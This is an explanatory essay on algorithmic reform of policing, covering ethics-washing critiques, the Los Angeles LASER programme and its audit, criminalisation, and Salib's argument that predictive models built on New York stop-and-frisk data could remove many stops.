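# Algorithmic reform of policing: ethics-washing, criminalisation and what the evidence shows

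## Police data tools, ethics-washing and criminalisation: what the terms mean

Algorithmic reform of policing means changing police work with a statistical or machine-learning tool, with the promise of making it fairer, less intrusive or more accountable. The tools range from maps that forecast burglaries to scores used to alert supervisors about individual officers. Police forces in the United States and Britain began to adopt them around 2010. Many critics call the result ethics-washing, which means using the language, committees or tools of ethics to make a practice look acceptable without substantially changing it. This criticism draws on an older argument about criminalisation, the process by which conduct or people come to be treated as criminal.

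Wilson, in *Policing* (2025), traces the spread of these tools to a series of outside events. The attacks of September 2001 pushed police forces to collect more data and link their databases. After the 2008 financial crisis cut their budgets, forces readily bought software that offered "more with less". When a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, American departments widely adopted body cameras, and the cloud companies that stored the footage also sold them analysis. Vendors and police leaders began to promote the technology as a cure for bias, violence and public distrust as well. It appealed to reformers because calculation might replace the flawed judgement of individual officers.

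### Four kinds of tool

The tools are easiest to tell apart by whether they analyse a place, a person, a street stop or a police officer. Predictive policing forecasts where crime will happen, or who will be involved in it, to direct police.

PredPol, the best-known place-based product, used the type, location and time of past crimes. It relied on the near-repeat effect, the tendency of one crime to be followed by similar ones nearby. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* traces its mathematics to a model of earthquake aftershocks. PredPol marked boxes on a map, each roughly 500 feet across, where the risk of property crime looked highest, and patrol officers in Los Angeles used them to decide where to spend time between calls. Risk terrain modelling, developed by two criminologists at Rutgers University, adds features of the place, such as bus stops, liquor stores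 and vacant buildings, and gives each patch of the map a score. It does not predict when a crime will happen, so it is more useful for deciding on repairs to a place than for planning a shift.

A police data tool's results depend heavily on which records it uses. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, a survey of tools mainly in the United States, explains that arrests for drug and nuisance offences partly reflect whom officers choose to investigate. A forecast trained on those arrests sends officers back to the same streets, where they make more arrests, creating a feedback loop. The Los Angeles police chose PredPol partly because it did not use arrest data. Leaving out arrests only partly solves the problem, because crime reports also include offences that officers went looking for. Emergency calls may skew the data too. In New Delhi, where police map crime from calls and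 police reports, wealthier residents may call more often and give details that the system can use.

Person-based tools produce lists of individuals. Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being a "party to violence", as shooter or victim, and the city declined to disclose the variables used to calculate the scores. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office gave people points for arrests, for being suspected of certain offences, and for appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a witness or victim. Analysts reviewed the totals and named "prolific offenders", whom deputies then visited repeatedly, often at night. Operation LASER in Los Angeles similarly ranked "chronic offenders". London's Metropolitan Police kept a Gangs Matrix from 2011, which coded people red, amber or green by their risk of gang violence. Before 2019, roughly 38%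 of those on it were green with a risk score of zero. People on the matrix were more than twice as likely as others to be stopped and searched, although this doesn't show that being listed caused the stops.

Some police data tools are aimed at Terry stops, which are named after the US Supreme Court case *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). The Court upheld the conduct of an officer who had patted down men he suspected of planning a robbery and had found guns. EBSCO's *Terry v. Ohio* explains that the ruling lets police make a brief stop and a limited search on "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than the probable cause required for an arrest. To pat down, or frisk, the person, the officer must also believe that they are carrying a weapon.

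According to *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018), New York police used the power to stop around 600,000 people in 2011, and around 90% of the stops led to no evidence of a crime. The hit rate, the share of stops or searches that find what the officer was looking for, was therefore about one in ten. It would be no higher, and probably much lower, if only weapons counted, so interpreting a hit rate requires knowing what counts as a hit.

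*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) contains a working example of a stop tool, built on New York's records. Its model combined many small decision trees to estimate the probability that a frisk would find a weapon. It used 33 facts available before the officer decided whether to frisk, including the time, the location, the reason for the stop and whether a crime scene was near. The researchers fitted the model on 80% of their training records and checked it on the other 20%. They could use only records of people whom officers had frisked, because nobody knows what the others were carrying. Some of the inputs are the officer's own account of events, including vague reasons such as "furtive movements". The researchers used the model to study discrimination, but a police force could show the same estimate to an officer before a frisk, or use it to forbid the kinds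 of stop in which officers almost never find anything.

Hit rates are also used to test for bias. The reasoning is that if officers apply one standard to everyone, searches of minority drivers should find contraband as often as searches of white drivers. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (2017) applied this outcome test in nine states. Searches of Hispanic drivers succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, while black and white drivers had generally comparable hit rates. The test can mislead because a hit rate reflects the average chance that the people searched are carrying contraband, which can differ between groups even when officers use the same cut-off. Suppose officers search anyone with more than a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If the people above that cut-off average a 60% chance in one group and 30% in another,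 the first group's hit rate will be twice the second's.

The court-appointed monitor that still audits New York's police stops found that 83% of self-initiated stops in the last quarter of 2025 were lawful, but only 63% of the frisks and 57% of the searches made during them were (NYPD Monitor, 2026). Lawful frisks were 2.5 times as likely as unlawful ones to lead to an arrest, and lawful searches were almost four times as likely. An arrest is not always a hit, because it may result from something other than what the officer was looking for, but the pattern suggests that frisks and searches with better legal grounds tend to get better results.

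Early intervention systems apply similar statistical methods to the police themselves. They use complaints, use-of-force reports and other personnel records to flag officers at risk of misconduct. A supervisor then decides whether to counsel, retrain or reassign the officer. A false alarm may lead to an unwelcome meeting for the officer, whereas in Pasco County a false alarm sent deputies to a family's home.

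Standalone forecasting products have largely receded, and the R Street Institute finds that their functions are moving into wider suites of police software and "real-time crime centers". New uses keep appearing. In September 2026, Techdirt reported on its *predictive policing* pages that the news site 404 Media had found US Border Patrol units analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who then pull over drivers nobody suspects of a specific crime.

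### Ethics-washing, from technology companies to police

The term "ethics-washing" comes from "greenwashing" and, before that, "whitewashing". Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, defines it as appearing to take an ethical worry about AI seriously and then disposing of it with a meaningless seal of approval. Harcourt compares this to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

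The term "ethics-washing" entered the debate about technology companies around 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits it to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner objected that policy makers who could not or would not regulate were turning to ethics as an easier substitute. In one of Wagner's examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team told a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

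Wagner did not dismiss the whole enterprise, and set out six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously:

- early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake
- independent outside oversight
- openness about why decisions were taken
- a stable and justified list of standards
- no use of ethics as a replacement for fundamental rights
- a clear statement of what happens when the framework and the law conflict.

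Some police programmes would fail on openness alone. The R Street Institute notes that basic facts about the prediction programmes in Los Angeles became public only after years of litigation over public records.

The charge of ethics-washing entered criminal justice through a dispute over the courts' use of risk scores. In 2018 California was considering a bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of these scores to decide who stays in jail before trial. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded, drafted a statement on using the scores responsibly. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and several colleagues opposed the scores outright. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame recounts a colleague's warning that academic and non-profit members of the Partnership were "serving a legitimating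 function" without holding any power in it. This is one participant's account of the dispute. Ochigame also reports that the Partnership conceded in its final statement that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention.

The accusation of ethics-washing takes a different form in policing. A technology company that wants to look ethical publishes principles or appoints a board, whereas a police department can point to the data tool itself. Barabas (2020), in *Beyond Bias*, describes data-driven systems spreading through American criminal law partly as an answer to accusations of discrimination. The US defence lawyers' association, the NACDL, expresses the same worry with the term "tech-washing", which means giving skewed police data a look of objectivity. Techdirt's *New Report On Predictive Policing Shows How New Tech Is Giving Us Little More Than The Same Old Racism*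 discusses the NACDL's use of the term.

### Three charges under one name

Critics use the one word for at least three accusations, and evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on the others.

The mildest accusation of ethics-washing is that a police tool changes nothing, and officers go on stopping and arresting the same people. Researchers can confirm or refute this by comparing stop records with those from a similar area without the tool. Ben Green's introduction to the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) makes the equivalent point about company ethics codes, arguing that their principles are too abstract to guide any particular act and that the boards overseeing them cannot veto a project.

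Others object that the tool distracts from better measures. Green argues that attention to engineers' design choices draws scrutiny away from business models and monopoly power. In policing, a long dispute over whether a score is accurate can keep people from asking whether police should be handling the problem at all. This objection is much harder to test, because it depends on what a city would otherwise have done with the money and attention. A critic who raises it should identify an alternative that had a real chance of being adopted.

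The most serious accusation is that the tool strengthens the practice reformers hoped to correct. Rahman (2022), in *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform*, argues that police have long used reform to gain resources and political cover, and that data lends their violence "a veneer of scientific objectivity". Rahman, a lawyer who works with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, points to the 1960s, when outrage over police dogs and fire hoses led to federal laws that brought departments more money and equipment. Evidence for this accusation would come from changes in budgets, legal powers and public standing. A forecast that has no effect on the street may still help a department win a grant or calm a city council. A department can also gain authority from a tool that reduces stops.

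Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies have used the word "ethics" to resist regulation, but also warns against "ethics bashing", which treats moral argument as mere public relations or as a poor rival to law and politics. In the longer version of the paper, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, she uses moral reasoning to conclude that corporate ethics programmes are by and large wrong. One of her examples of a moral question is whether a machine-learning system can lead to fairer criminal enforcement. Both critics and vendors of such systems are doing ethics when they answer it. It is therefore sensible to find out what a police ethics committee has the power to stop before calling it ethics-washing.

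Harcourt also cautions against blaming AI for human failings, a habit he calls "us-washing". Police data are a good example. If arrest records reflect biased enforcement, the bias was there before any software processed them.

### Criminalisation: law, enforcement and record

Criminalisation has three layers: law, enforcement and the record. Legislatures decide which conduct is a crime. Police decide which breaches to act on and against whom, and they have the most discretion over low-level enforcement (stops, citations and arrests for minor offences). The resulting record stays with the person afterwards.

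Records affect people well beyond any court sentence. Peter Salib's *Abolition by Algorithm* reviews research that links contact with American criminal enforcement to unemployment, broken families and early death. Chicago's inspector general found that interventions under the Strategic Subject List attached consequences even to arrests that had never led to a conviction, and in Pasco County an arrest added points towards the next round of police visits.

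Salib suggests thinking of such harm as having a reproduction rate, like a virus. If each arrest leads on average to *R* further arrests, and *R* is below one, a single arrest produces an average of 1/(1 − *R*) arrests in total, including itself. That total is two when *R* is 0.5 and five when *R* is 0.8. If *R* is one or more, the expected total grows without limit. Salib hypothesises that this could explain why policing compounds for some racial groups and not for others, and expects less policing overall to lower the rate for everyone.

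Fare evasion shows how one layer can change without the others. In a hypothetical city, riding without a ticket is a minor crime, and an officer at the barrier may warn, fine or arrest. The police use a forecast to move officers from quiet stations to the few where robberies cluster, and arrests for unpaid fares fall from 1,000 a year to 400. Enforcement has changed, and 600 fewer people a year get an arrest and a record. The law has not changed, so a new police chief could bring the arrests back without asking the legislature. The effects of a record have not changed either, because employers' background checks still find the entries for the 400 and for everyone arrested in earlier years. Changing those layers would require lawmakers to make fare evasion a civil matter, or courts to seal old records.

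The same forecast could instead lead to more arrests. Officers posted at a busy station to deter robbery will often see people jump the barrier, and may arrest more of them.

Writers on police tools take three broad positions. Critics such as Rahman hold that data-driven reform is ethics-washing that gives policing new resources and authority, and that communities should work to end policing rather than refine it. Salib's *Algorithmic Abolitionism* proposes using predictive methods to remove as many stops, patrols and prison terms as possible without letting crime rise. Gradualists, including the R Street Institute and Chohlas-Wood (2026) in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, hold that well-governed tools can improve policing step by step, partly because reform requires more careful scrutiny than overstretched staff can provide.

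## The case that algorithmic reform legitimises existing policing

Critics such as Rahman go further than calling police data tools inaccurate or biased. They argue that a tool can work exactly as promised and still help an unjust practice survive. At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

1. A police force loses public trust, perhaps after a killing or a scandal.
2. Police leaders, vendors and many reformers put the trouble down to biased or inefficient decisions by officers, rather than to the amount of policing or the laws that officers enforce.
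3. They present a data tool as the cure.
4. The tool brings the force money, more data and a claim to objectivity.
5. Officers carry on policing the same people for the same things, but the force now has a better reputation and is harder to oppose.

Evidence can support or refute most of these steps, because they describe events. It is harder to settle whether reformers are wrong to blame officers' decisions, because that depends partly on how much policing there ought to be. The argument also assumes that the surviving practice is unjust. Someone who thinks patrols protect poor neighbourhoods could accept all five steps and be glad that the police had recovered some trust.

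If a city would have kept the same officers and laws without the tool, the tool has not prolonged existing policing. It can legitimise a police force only if it makes people think better of the force, which surveys and experiments can test.

### Where the critics differ

Rahman argues from history, citing August Vollmer as well as the federal spending of the 1960s. Vollmer became chief of the Los Angeles police in 1923, and many in law enforcement call him the father of modern American policing. He wanted officers to have better training, equipment and science, and the training included eugenics. Rahman sees the same faith in data and experiment behind modern lists of risky people. Scientific reform and racism have gone together before, but this history can't establish how often reform enlarges policing, because a fair count would have to include the reforms that reduced it.

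The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group formed in 2011 in the Skid Row district of Los Angeles, extends the argument to the people who supervise police technology. In *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform*, the coalition uses "surveillance bureaucracy" to mean the oversight bodies, transparency rules and audits that develop around police tools. It objects that they imply surveillance can be done correctly if somebody supervises it.

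The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* gives two examples from surveillance reform. New York's POST Act of June 2020 left the police to write the policies for their own surveillance technology and to audit its impact. Within months, the law's supporters were calling it weak. In Los Angeles, the coalition obtained emails about a private presentation by Brian Hofer, who runs the non-profit Secure Justice. Hofer was proposing a law under which officials would approve police technology, and he told the police that under this model "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected".

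The coalition also objects to who pays for reform. In 2017 the Los Angeles police hired the Policing Project at New York University to consult the public on body-camera policy. The project takes money from Axon, which sells body cameras, and the department later paid Axon $36 million for cameras, storage and analysis. This is a clear conflict of interest, although it doesn't prove that Axon's money shaped the advice or that the advice led to the sale.

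Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, argues that data scientists who try to stay neutral end up supporting the existing order. For example, if a police department asks an analyst to forecast car thefts so that it can send patrols, someone has already decided that car theft is the priority and that patrols are the response. An analyst who doesn't question those decisions helps to carry them out. Green concludes that even a perfectly accurate and fair risk score could legitimise unjust practices and hinder deeper reform. He asks data scientists to argue openly about what their work is for, rather than stop it.

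Barabas objects to the debate about bias itself. Researchers either devise mathematical definitions of fairness or write standards of good practice, and Barabas thinks both groups neglect whether the tools reinforce punishment and make it seem natural. City officials could spend years checking whether a pretrial score makes equal errors for black and white defendants and never ask why the city jails so many people who have not been convicted. Barabas wants researchers to use an abolitionist understanding of prisons and police to develop better questions and data.

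Anderson, in *Reaction to: “Beyond Bias”*, accepts this criticism of the bias debate but finds the abolitionist remedy impractical, partly because it would rely on qualitative data that are subjective and hard to measure. This objection concerns Barabas's proposed replacement for current practice. It doesn't justify current practice, and Anderson doesn't claim that it does.

Abolitionists use the term "reformist reform" for a change that leaves an institution with more money, reach or standing than before. Akbar, a law professor, argues against such changes in *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform*, written after the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Akbar argues that legal scholars increasingly accept that police violence is routine and mostly lawful, yet keep proposing to train, equip or regulate the police better. If the law permits most of the violence, officers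 can follow the law more closely and still do most of the harm. A tool that only raises the share of lawful stops could likewise leave most of the harm in place.

Eaglin, also a legal scholar, is sceptical of both adjusting the tools and banning them. *Racializing Algorithms* deals mainly with risk scores for bail and sentencing, which became popular partly because reformers thought human prejudice too stubborn to overcome without a machine. Eaglin objects that this treats racism as a fact of nature, when people and laws produce it. A court could abolish its risk score and still keep that belief, along with the racial hierarchy it supports. *Opening the Black Box*, Eaglin's essay for the tenth anniversary of the Ferguson protests, again warns against concentrating on particular technologies. Eaglin admits that readers looking for a legal fix may be disappointed. The argument is also hard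 to test, because it concerns habits of thought that stop records and budgets would not reveal.

### Operation LASER

Rahman and the coalition base much of their case on Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration). It began under a federal scheme that paid ten police agencies to work with researchers on "effective, efficient, and economical" ways to deal with crime. The Los Angeles police and their research partner, Justice & Security Strategies, started work in 2009. Officers first used the programme in the Newton district in September 2011, and by 2018 it had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police districts.

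The fullest account is in the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. The commission, a civilian board that oversees the department, ordered the review in August 2018, after the coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union spoke at a special meeting.

LASER's designers set out to "extract" violent repeat offenders and gang members from neighbourhoods. They compared this to laser surgery, in which a doctor uses modern technology to "remove tumors or improve eyesight", and expected it to cause less disruption than flooding an area with patrols. The department called visible police presence "dosage" and the people on its lists "chronic" offenders. The Intercept (2018) reported that the coalition accused the programme of "pathologizing" individuals and whole neighbourhoods.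 The surgical comparison does narrow the debate to how precisely police remove people, because it assumes that those people should be removed.

To choose people, analysts read arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, which are officers' notes on people they have stopped and questioned. They then searched police databases through Palantir, a commercial data platform, and awarded points. Under the original rules a person received:

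- five points for being a gang member
- five for being on parole or probation
- five for any past arrest with a handgun
- five for any violent crime on their record
- one for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years, which staff explained as a field interview linked to an incident with a gun.

A gang member on probation with three such contacts would therefore have 13 points without any violent crime or handgun arrest. In 2017 the department changed the rules to give five points for each violent-crime arrest and each gun incident in the previous two years. Each district, even one with little violence, was supposed to list at least 12 people, starting with the highest scores.

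Officers received bulletins with each listed person's photograph, address and record. They could send the person a letter, check for warrants, check compliance with parole or knock on the door. The approved bulletin said that being listed was not grounds for a stop or an arrest. One district's bulletins nevertheless told officers to stop the person, or in later versions to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". A programme document advised that stops should be constitutional and legal "in many situations".

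LASER also covered places. Analysts drew boxes around clusters of gun crime, and officers spent spare time in these zones. There were 40 zones by December 2018. Officers also picked out "anchor points" in or near the zones, which were places they connected with crime, mostly shops and other businesses. Programme materials suggested evictions and changes to business licences, but the Inspector General's office found few signs of either in the database, which mostly recorded patrols and conversations with owners.

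Practice varied widely among the eight districts that the Inspector General's office visited. Five chose people based on informal recommendations from officers, and two didn't use the points at all. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Two took no follow-up action, while another told patrol officers to try to contact the people on its list every day.

The audit doesn't show that the lists seriously harmed the people on them, or that they were harmless. Almost 30% of those in the database had no follow-up entries, and officers failed to find the person in about 70% of attempted parole or probation checks. But 34% of all entries recorded arrests and 14% recorded stops, and the Inspector General's office usually couldn't tell whether LASER had prompted them.

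The evidence on crime is no clearer. Justice & Security Strategies credited LASER with cutting homicides in Newton from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The firm was evaluating a programme it had helped to design, and it received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in federal grants. Across the city, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones between 2017 and 2018, and by 4% elsewhere in the same districts. The Inspector General's office advised against strong conclusions, partly because parked, unoccupied cars accounted for about half of the police time logged in the zones, three of which contained police buildings.

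### Checking the critics' figures

Rahman and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition say that nearly half of the people LASER targeted were black. The Inspector General's office looked up the race of everyone on the active lists in August 2018 and found a lower share.

| | Active LASER lists, August 2018 | Arrests for serious violent crime, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 53.2% | 49% |
| Black | 30.9% | 34% |
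| White | 14.6% | 12% |
| Other | 1.3% | 5% |

Black people make up about 9% of the city's population, so their share of the lists was more than three times their share of the population. Rahman puts the ratio at around five. His figure comes from a 2021 coalition report and may describe different lists, because the Inspector General's office did not look up the race of the 403 people marked inactive. For black people to make up 48% of the whole database, they would have to be about 58% of the inactive entries.

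The lists' racial make-up was close to that of people arrested for serious violence, which supports the view that the lists reflected the racial pattern of arrests rather than adding a new skew. Critics can reply that arrests reflect police decisions as well as crime, but this objection is weaker for homicide and robbery than for drug offences.

Rahman also writes that a fifth of those targeted had no past arrests, citing the Inspector General, but this misreads the source. The cited page shows that 112 of the 637 people in the database, or 18%, had zero points, apparently because some districts never calculated any, and a missing score does not mean that someone had no arrests. Inquest's *Carceral AI is here. It’s time to fight back* repeats the claim as a fifth having "no prior police contact". Rahman co-wrote the longer report behind that article, so the repetition is not independent support.

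The audit contains better evidence for the same complaint. The programme was meant for violent repeat offenders, but 44% of the 255 people with itemised scores had at most one recorded arrest for a violent crime. Of these, 34 had none and 78 had one.

The most serious claim comes from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which counts six men and boys whom police killed in or around LASER zones during six months of 2016. All were black or Latino, and four were shot in the back. The Inspector General's office found no case in the most serious category of force that appeared connected with LASER activity, but it searched only for people in the offender database. Someone killed in a zone may not have been in that database, so both findings could be true. The locations alone don't show that LASER caused the deaths, because police drew the zones where gun crime was concentrated. Showing that it did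 would require records of why the officers were there each time.

Rahman misdates a proposal for more targeted policing in areas with a higher percentage of African-American residents. He reports that LASER's architects made it "when designing LASER", but the document he quotes dates from June 2016, nearly five years after the launch in Newton. The proposal could have influenced LASER's later expansion, but it can't have guided the original design.

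### What replaced it

The department stopped entering data on chronic offenders in August 2018, and the audit came out the following March. In April 2019, police chief Michel Moore responded to the audit with a memo promising changes (Associated Press, 2019), and LASER ended that month. "Crime reduction strategies are never static," Moore wrote (Police Magazine, 2019).

A year later, in April 2020, the department also dropped PredPol. Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that this was because of community organising rather than the COVID-19 outbreak. That month the department announced a new framework called Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing.

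*Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021), the department's own guidebook, puts increasing trust between police and public first among its three goals, ahead of reducing crime and helping victims. Hackman and colleagues accept that relying only on proactive suppression often leaves neighbourhoods feeling "over-policed, singled out, and unnerved". District commanders are to answer for fair treatment and public opinion as much as for crime figures. The department also expanded to ten sites a programme in which officers run sports and education activities with families in and around housing developments.

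The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020) described the offender work as a reorganisation of LASER's, and "micro-geographic locations" as a new name for hot spots. The coalition has a good case on places and software, because police still choose small areas with high or rising crime, now called Neighborhood Engagement Areas, and they kept Palantir and the department's existing crime-mapping system.

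The offender work changed more. Under the new framework, officers concentrate on people on parole, probation or another form of supervision after release, which is close to what the Inspector General's office had suggested. Officers now select people by legal status instead of the police's own points, although they may also use a risk rating from the county. During the audit, the department proposed including only people with a history of serious violent crime, but the guidebook by Hackman and colleagues adds property crime. It advises a district with a surge in car theft to check on residents under supervision who have convictions for it.

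The guidebook states that supervising specific individuals has a significant impact on crime rates, but it cites a federal study of how often released prisoners reoffend. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition also points out that this is not evidence that police attention prevents crime.

The software company PredPol also changed its language, renaming itself Geolitica and replacing the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published an email that the law professor Andrew Ferguson sent to a product manager at another prediction business. Ferguson suggested a product branded solely for police accountability, which could work the same way as the existing one but be "just pitched differently". This is a plain proposal for ethics-washing, but it came from an outside academic and doesn't prove that the company acted on it.

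Los Angeles therefore only partly fits the legitimation argument. LASER's stated aim was to reduce gun and gang violence, and its designers did not present it as a cure for public distrust. The language of trust and accountability appears mainly in the framework that replaced it. The department did claim that its methods were objective, according to Courthouse News. But the federal grants for LASER came to only about $900,000 over eight years, in a department that spends billions a year. The department also spent about $1.8 million a year on Palantir, which it used for many purposes besides LASER. In 2021 it asked for $213 million in extra funding and, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, included Hofer's reform proposals in the request. That figure doesn't show how much money the department received or how much the reform language helped it get.

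The LASER case also complicates the idea of surveillance bureaucracy. The summary of the coalition's *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018) rejects the goal of more "transparency" and "oversight" of the police. Yet an oversight body's audit helped end LASER, and that audit remains the best source of evidence against the programme. The coalition can answer that the auditors never recommended closing LASER. They asked for written rules, better training and a better database, and welcomed the department's plan for "precision policing".

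### Would this condemn every reform?

Akbar distinguishes reforms by whether they shrink policing, which lets critics support some reforms even if any improvement helps the police to look better. Abolitionist organisers constantly campaign for reforms, such as moving public money from police and prisons to other services, and Akbar treats these as steps towards a society that doesn't depend on police. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's letter made similar demands. It asked the Police Commission to cancel the Palantir contract and end the programmes aimed at offenders and locations, which the commission could do while keeping a police force.

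The distinction works well except when a reform both reduces policing and improves its reputation. Suppose a police force uses a model to identify the frisks that almost never find a weapon, and forbids them. Frisks fall by half, the budget stays the same and residents trust the police more. The change reduces the reach of policing, but it is also a reformist reform because it improves the standing of the police. A critic who opposes it has to explain why denying the police a better reputation matters more than sparing people these frisks. The Inquest article acknowledges that reducing algorithmic bias can sometimes lessen harm, but argues that trying to make these tools unbiased works against abolition.

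Green considers a related complaint from data scientists, that critics let the perfect be the enemy of the good. He replies that projects for "social good" tend to rest on vague, unstated political assumptions. It is fair to ask a police force that promises improvement to state its assumptions, and critics should state theirs too. If critics treat a rejected reform as proof that policing cannot change, and an accepted reform as proof of co-optation, no result could count against their view. They could avoid this by saying in advance what result would show they were wrong about a particular tool, such as a lasting fall in stops without a rise in the police budget.

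### Without data, only hunches?

The other objection is that an officer without data must rely on personal judgement, the source of much of the bias. Rahman himself asks, "What should police use instead of data?" He answers that, without a commitment to abolition, nothing is left except the subjective racism that data was supposed to replace. He takes this as a reason to end policing.

Rahman's answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already find both kinds of policing intolerable. A city that will still have a police force next month has to give its officers some basis for deciding whom to stop. If a well-designed rule led them to stop fewer innocent people than their own judgement does, Rahman's answer gives the city no reason to refuse the rule in the meantime.

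LASER suggests a better reply, because its data never replaced officers' hunches. Most of the audited districts took names from officers' informal recommendations. The points depended on gang labels for which the programme had no clear standard, and on notes officers wrote themselves. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition adds that Los Angeles officers had recently been caught falsifying field interview cards. Rahman quotes an interview in which Mary Williams, whose grandson the police had killed, said that "it's police that put the data into the computer."

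A department that gives up prediction can still use data. For example, it could tell officers to answer calls for help and to make no stops for certain minor offences, then check the stop records to see whether they obeyed. The critics do not object to data as such. The Inquest article praises community projects that use data analysis to map surveillance equipment and to identify police officers who conceal their identities.

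## The case that algorithms could remove most police stops and patrols

Rahman argues that police without data can rely only on biased hunches, and takes this as a reason to end policing. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts much of the abolitionist complaint but thinks better predictions could address most of it. In *Abolition by Algorithm* (2025), he estimates that existing methods could remove between 42% and 88% of street stops, nearly all traffic stops and at least half of police patrols without increasing crime. The figures for street stops come from a detailed study of New York's records, while those for traffic stops and patrols depend much more on assumptions.

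### Why Salib opposes across-the-board cuts

Salib agrees with abolitionists that much of the harm of policing comes from its ordinary work. Officers have to stop, search and arrest people, and people can lose their jobs after a short spell in jail, even if prosecutors later drop the charges. He accepts that some reforms can help, such as hiring more Black and Hispanic officers, who make fewer stops in some cities. But he cites a study suggesting that replacing the tenth of a department's officers most prone to misconduct would reduce misconduct by only 4% to 6%.

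He disagrees with abolitionists about cutting police numbers everywhere at once. On days when a high terror alert brought more police onto the streets of Washington, DC, crime was 6.6% lower across the city and 15% lower on the National Mall. Another study he cites found that hiring 10 to 17 extra officers prevented about one homicide a year, with a larger per capita effect for Black victims. When New York sent surges of officers into high-crime areas, robberies there fell by 15%. These studies are a good reason not to cut patrols blindly, but they measure how many officers are in a place, so they don't show that stopping more people prevents crime.

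Salib thinks voters reasoned in much the same way. In June 2020, 41% of Democrats supported defunding the police, but only 25% did in 2021, after homicides had risen. He infers that many of them would still accept much less policing if crime stayed level.

His method is to rank people, stops or places by risk, remove enforcement from the lowest risk upward, and halt where crime would begin to rise. The clearest example is a bail simulation using New York records, in which an algorithm that chose which defendants to jail before trial could cut the number jailed by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, so they also calculated a worst case in which all of them would have offended, and the cut fell to 18.5%. Street stops pose a similar problem, because police records contain nothing about people whom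 officers left alone.

### The New York stop-and-frisk study

For street stops, Salib relies on *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016), which analysed 2.9 million stops that New York police recorded between 2008 and 2012. After each stop, the officer filled in a form giving the suspected crime, the reasons for suspicion and what happened. The researchers kept only the 760,502 stops for suspected criminal possession of a weapon, because such a stop clearly succeeds if the officer finds a weapon. Arrests would be a less reliable measure of success, since officers have some discretion over whether to make them.

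They estimated the chance of finding a weapon by logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a stop and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

P(weapon) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The facts included the time and place, the person's age, sex, race and build, the officer's reasons, and how often nearby weapon stops had found a weapon the year before. The model also had a weight for every pair of facts, so that a "suspicious object" could count for more in one precinct than in another. This made 7,705 variables. The researchers fitted the model on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on 288,158 from the following two years. Given one stop that had found a weapon and one that hadn't, the model gave the first a higher probability 83% of the time. Its predictions also closely matched the actual hit rates in different precincts and racial groups.

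Officers found weapons in only 3% of the test stops, and the estimated chance of finding one was below 1% in 43% of them. Goel and colleagues then ranked the stops by how likely they were to turn up a weapon and counted how many weapons officers would have found by making only the highest-ranked stops.

| Share of stops made, best first | Share of weapons found |
|---|---|
| 6% | 50% |
| 10% | 58% |
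| 50% | 87% |
| 58% | 90% |

Out of every 100,000 stops, officers would find about 3,000 weapons. The 42,000 stops least likely to turn up a weapon would account for only about 300 of them, or one for every 140 people stopped. Most of the weapons were knives, and only about 12% were guns. In 95% of the stops, the chance of finding a gun was below 1%.

The hit rate was 11% for white people, 3.6% for Hispanic people and 2.5% for Black people. Much of the gap came from location, because police made stops on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, especially public housing, where many residents are Black or Hispanic. The white hit rate was about 4.5 times the Black hit rate across the city, but on average twice as high within the same area.

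The researchers separated race from the other circumstances by changing only the race in the records of stopped Black people to white and recalculating the probabilities. The average rose from 2.5% to 3.8%, which suggests that officers stopped Black people on less evidence than similar white people. The data can't show whether officers wrongly believed that Black people were more likely to be armed or knowingly applied a lower standard. For Black people in public housing, location mattered more than race. Their hit rate was 1%, and changing their race to white raised the estimate to 1.3%, while moving the same stops to the street raised it to 2%.

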